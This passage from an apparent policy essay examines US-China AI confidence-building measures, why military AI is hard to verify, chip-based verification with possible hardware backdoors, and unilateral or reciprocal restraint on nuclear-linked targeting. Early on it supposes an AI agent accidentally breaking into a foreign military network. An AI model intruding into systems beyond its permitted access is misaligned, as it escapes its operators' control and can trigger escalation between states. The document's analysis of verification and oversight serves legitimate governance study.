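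The agreement did nothing to slow the competition. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Chinese planners who fear American AI therefore have little reason to feel safer.

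Lonergan classifies the 2026 steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements meant to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They include no limits, inspections or penalties, so she doesn't consider them arms control. Their value lies in preventing accidents from escalating. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by mistake, a prompt explanation might stop China from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack.

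Such a channel is useful only if someone answers and believes the message, and a real attacker could claim that its intrusion was an accident. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In mid-November 2026, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before an emergency.

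### Why military AI is hard to inspect

An agreement that limited what military AI could do would reassure a frightened rival more, but the rival would need to verify compliance. In nuclear arms control, inspectors can often measure something physical. The 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. Researchers can partly explain how some models work, but not well enough to prove to a suspicious government that a model won't do something the agreement prohibits.

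Software is also easy to copy, change and hide. An army could show inspectors a program that only schedules repairs, then replace it after the inspectors leave with one that searches for missile launchers. It could store the banned program on a few disks in an ordinary office.

Inspectors would learn more by examining the system's code, training data and sensors, but they would also learn what the system can find and how to fool it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security.

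Suppose that a state would gain 10 by cheating successfully and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. It has no incentive to cheat if they catch at least a quarter of violations. If the agreement is worth 5 to the state, it will admit inspectors only if the inspections harm its security by less than 5. Counting missiles in silos might harm it by only 1, since the silos are visible to satellites anyway. Examining targeting software closely enough to catch a quarter of violations might harm it by 8, in which case no agreement is possible even though both sides want one.

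Governments may also prefer to delay an agreement. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes states' wish to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology, citing *The Opacity Trap*, Justin Canfil's 2026 article on why states delay governing emerging technologies. A government that doesn't yet know which uses of AI will matter could agree to give up the most useful ones. But if it waits until its army relies on a system, that system may be harder to give up.

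Perry World House argues that people often overstate these obstacles. AI changes quickly, but militaries adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now could remain relevant for years. Commercial companies have also made many of their testing methods public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The point about slow adoption would be weaker if the Pentagon fielded new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth has ordered.

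### Verification built into chips

One proposal is to inspect the hardware, which is harder to copy than software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would confirm certain facts about the chip's past use, such as whether it had taken part in a banned training run, and could block some uses. Another country could then check compliance without seeing everything the computer was doing.

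Both sides would have to trust the processor, but a country that helped design it might leave a hidden weakness, or backdoor, for its spies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down if their outputs didn't match. They think that a chip's logic is relatively easy to check, but that physical protection against tampering is much less mature and may need a new design.

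Factories could also produce compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample, perhaps one in every 1,000. If n chips are compromised and inspectors test a share p of all chips, the chance that they test at least one bad chip is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tested, inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one bad chip when there are 1,000 of them, and a 99 per cent chance when there are 5,000. The chance falls to about 10 per cent with 100 bad chips and 0.1 per cent with one. Large-scale cheating is therefore risky, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from a protected system might require only one compromised device.

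A country could also secretly build chips without the extra processor or stockpile existing ones. Aarne and Petrie expect a registry of factories and data centres, together with national intelligence agencies, to find most large stocks, but accept that small ones would go undetected. This might be enough for an agreement on training the most powerful models, which takes huge numbers of chips. It would do less to limit many of the military uses that threaten nuclear stability, since a program that recognises missile launchers can run on far fewer chips.

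### Steps that need no inspection

Governments can take several steps without checking on each other. Their effects depend partly on what the rival wants:

| Step | If the rival is afraid | If the rival is ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Incident agreement | Fewer accidents that look like attacks | Also useful, unless the rival lies about an incident |
| Shared testing methods | Fewer failures on both sides | Fewer failures, but the rival's weapons may improve |
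| Fail-safe review | Less risk of a mistaken launch | The same |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | The rival can avoid nuclear systems in a conventional war | The rival can see which systems to attack |
| Forces that are harder to find | Helpful if they don't also threaten the rival | A first strike becomes less attractive |

Agreements to prevent military incidents work best when both sides can see a violation. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other by aiming guns or missile launchers. A captain could see whether the other ship was complying. Governments could agree on similar rules for drones that meet at sea, but AI agents in a computer network are harder to observe.

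The United States and China also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Better methods would help a government that wants reliable software, but a government that expects its rival to cut tests short could still do the same.

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It warns that older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which may not be true of AI. A review could also examine the warning and advisory software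 that the pledges leave out. The main weakness of these reviews is that the military may ignore the findings and outsiders may never learn of them.

Separate networks would address the danger that worries Ford most, inadvertent escalation after conventional strikes on shared command systems. Ford thinks AI could increase this danger by making it harder for leaders to follow their own side's battle plan. He doubts that anyone knows how to train a system both to win battles and to judge an enemy leader's fears.

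If a country separates its nuclear networks from its conventional ones, an attacker who wants to avoid nuclear escalation can spare the nuclear networks. But separation is expensive, and a country may prefer to leave them mixed in the hope that fear of escalation will protect its conventional forces. In the meantime, the attacker can have people who understand nuclear escalation check the target list.

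Hiding forces better is the most reliable step against an ambitious rival, because it works without the rival's cooperation. In the earlier exchange-model example, moving half of each side's warheads to hidden submarines nearly removed the advantage of striking first. But new submarines or launchers, like other build-ups, may alarm the rival.

### Whether rivals would exploit restraint

Sceptics think agreements mostly restrain the side that keeps them. Their strongest precedent is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people. A ban on using AI to track missile launchers would be at least as easy to evade.

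Ford adds that deterrence needs some risk of escalation. Removing all of that risk could make conventional war more likely, by the logic of the stability–instability paradox.

These objections are good reasons to reject a ban that nobody can verify, if keeping it while the rival cheated would be dangerous. They don't apply to a fail-safe review, or to keeping a president in charge of nuclear decisions, because both would make the United States safer even if Russia and China did neither. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value, so Soviet cheating harmed the United States less than it might have.

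The steps a country can most safely take alone do little to reassure a rival. China would probably be most reassured if the United States stopped looking for China's mobile launchers, but the United States would be giving up something valuable, and China couldn't be sure that it had stopped.

Rivals have sometimes got around this problem by taking turns to make concessions. In September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later said that Russia hadn't kept all its promises. Conditions were unusually good, because the Cold War was ending and both governments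 feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads.

A similar first step with AI would have to carry little risk if the other side cheated. The United States could, for example, announce that its targeting software will flag any site linked to Chinese nuclear command, and that a senior officer must approve any attack on such a site. China couldn't verify this in peacetime. But in a conventional war it would see which sites the United States had spared, when it most needed to know whether a first strike was coming.
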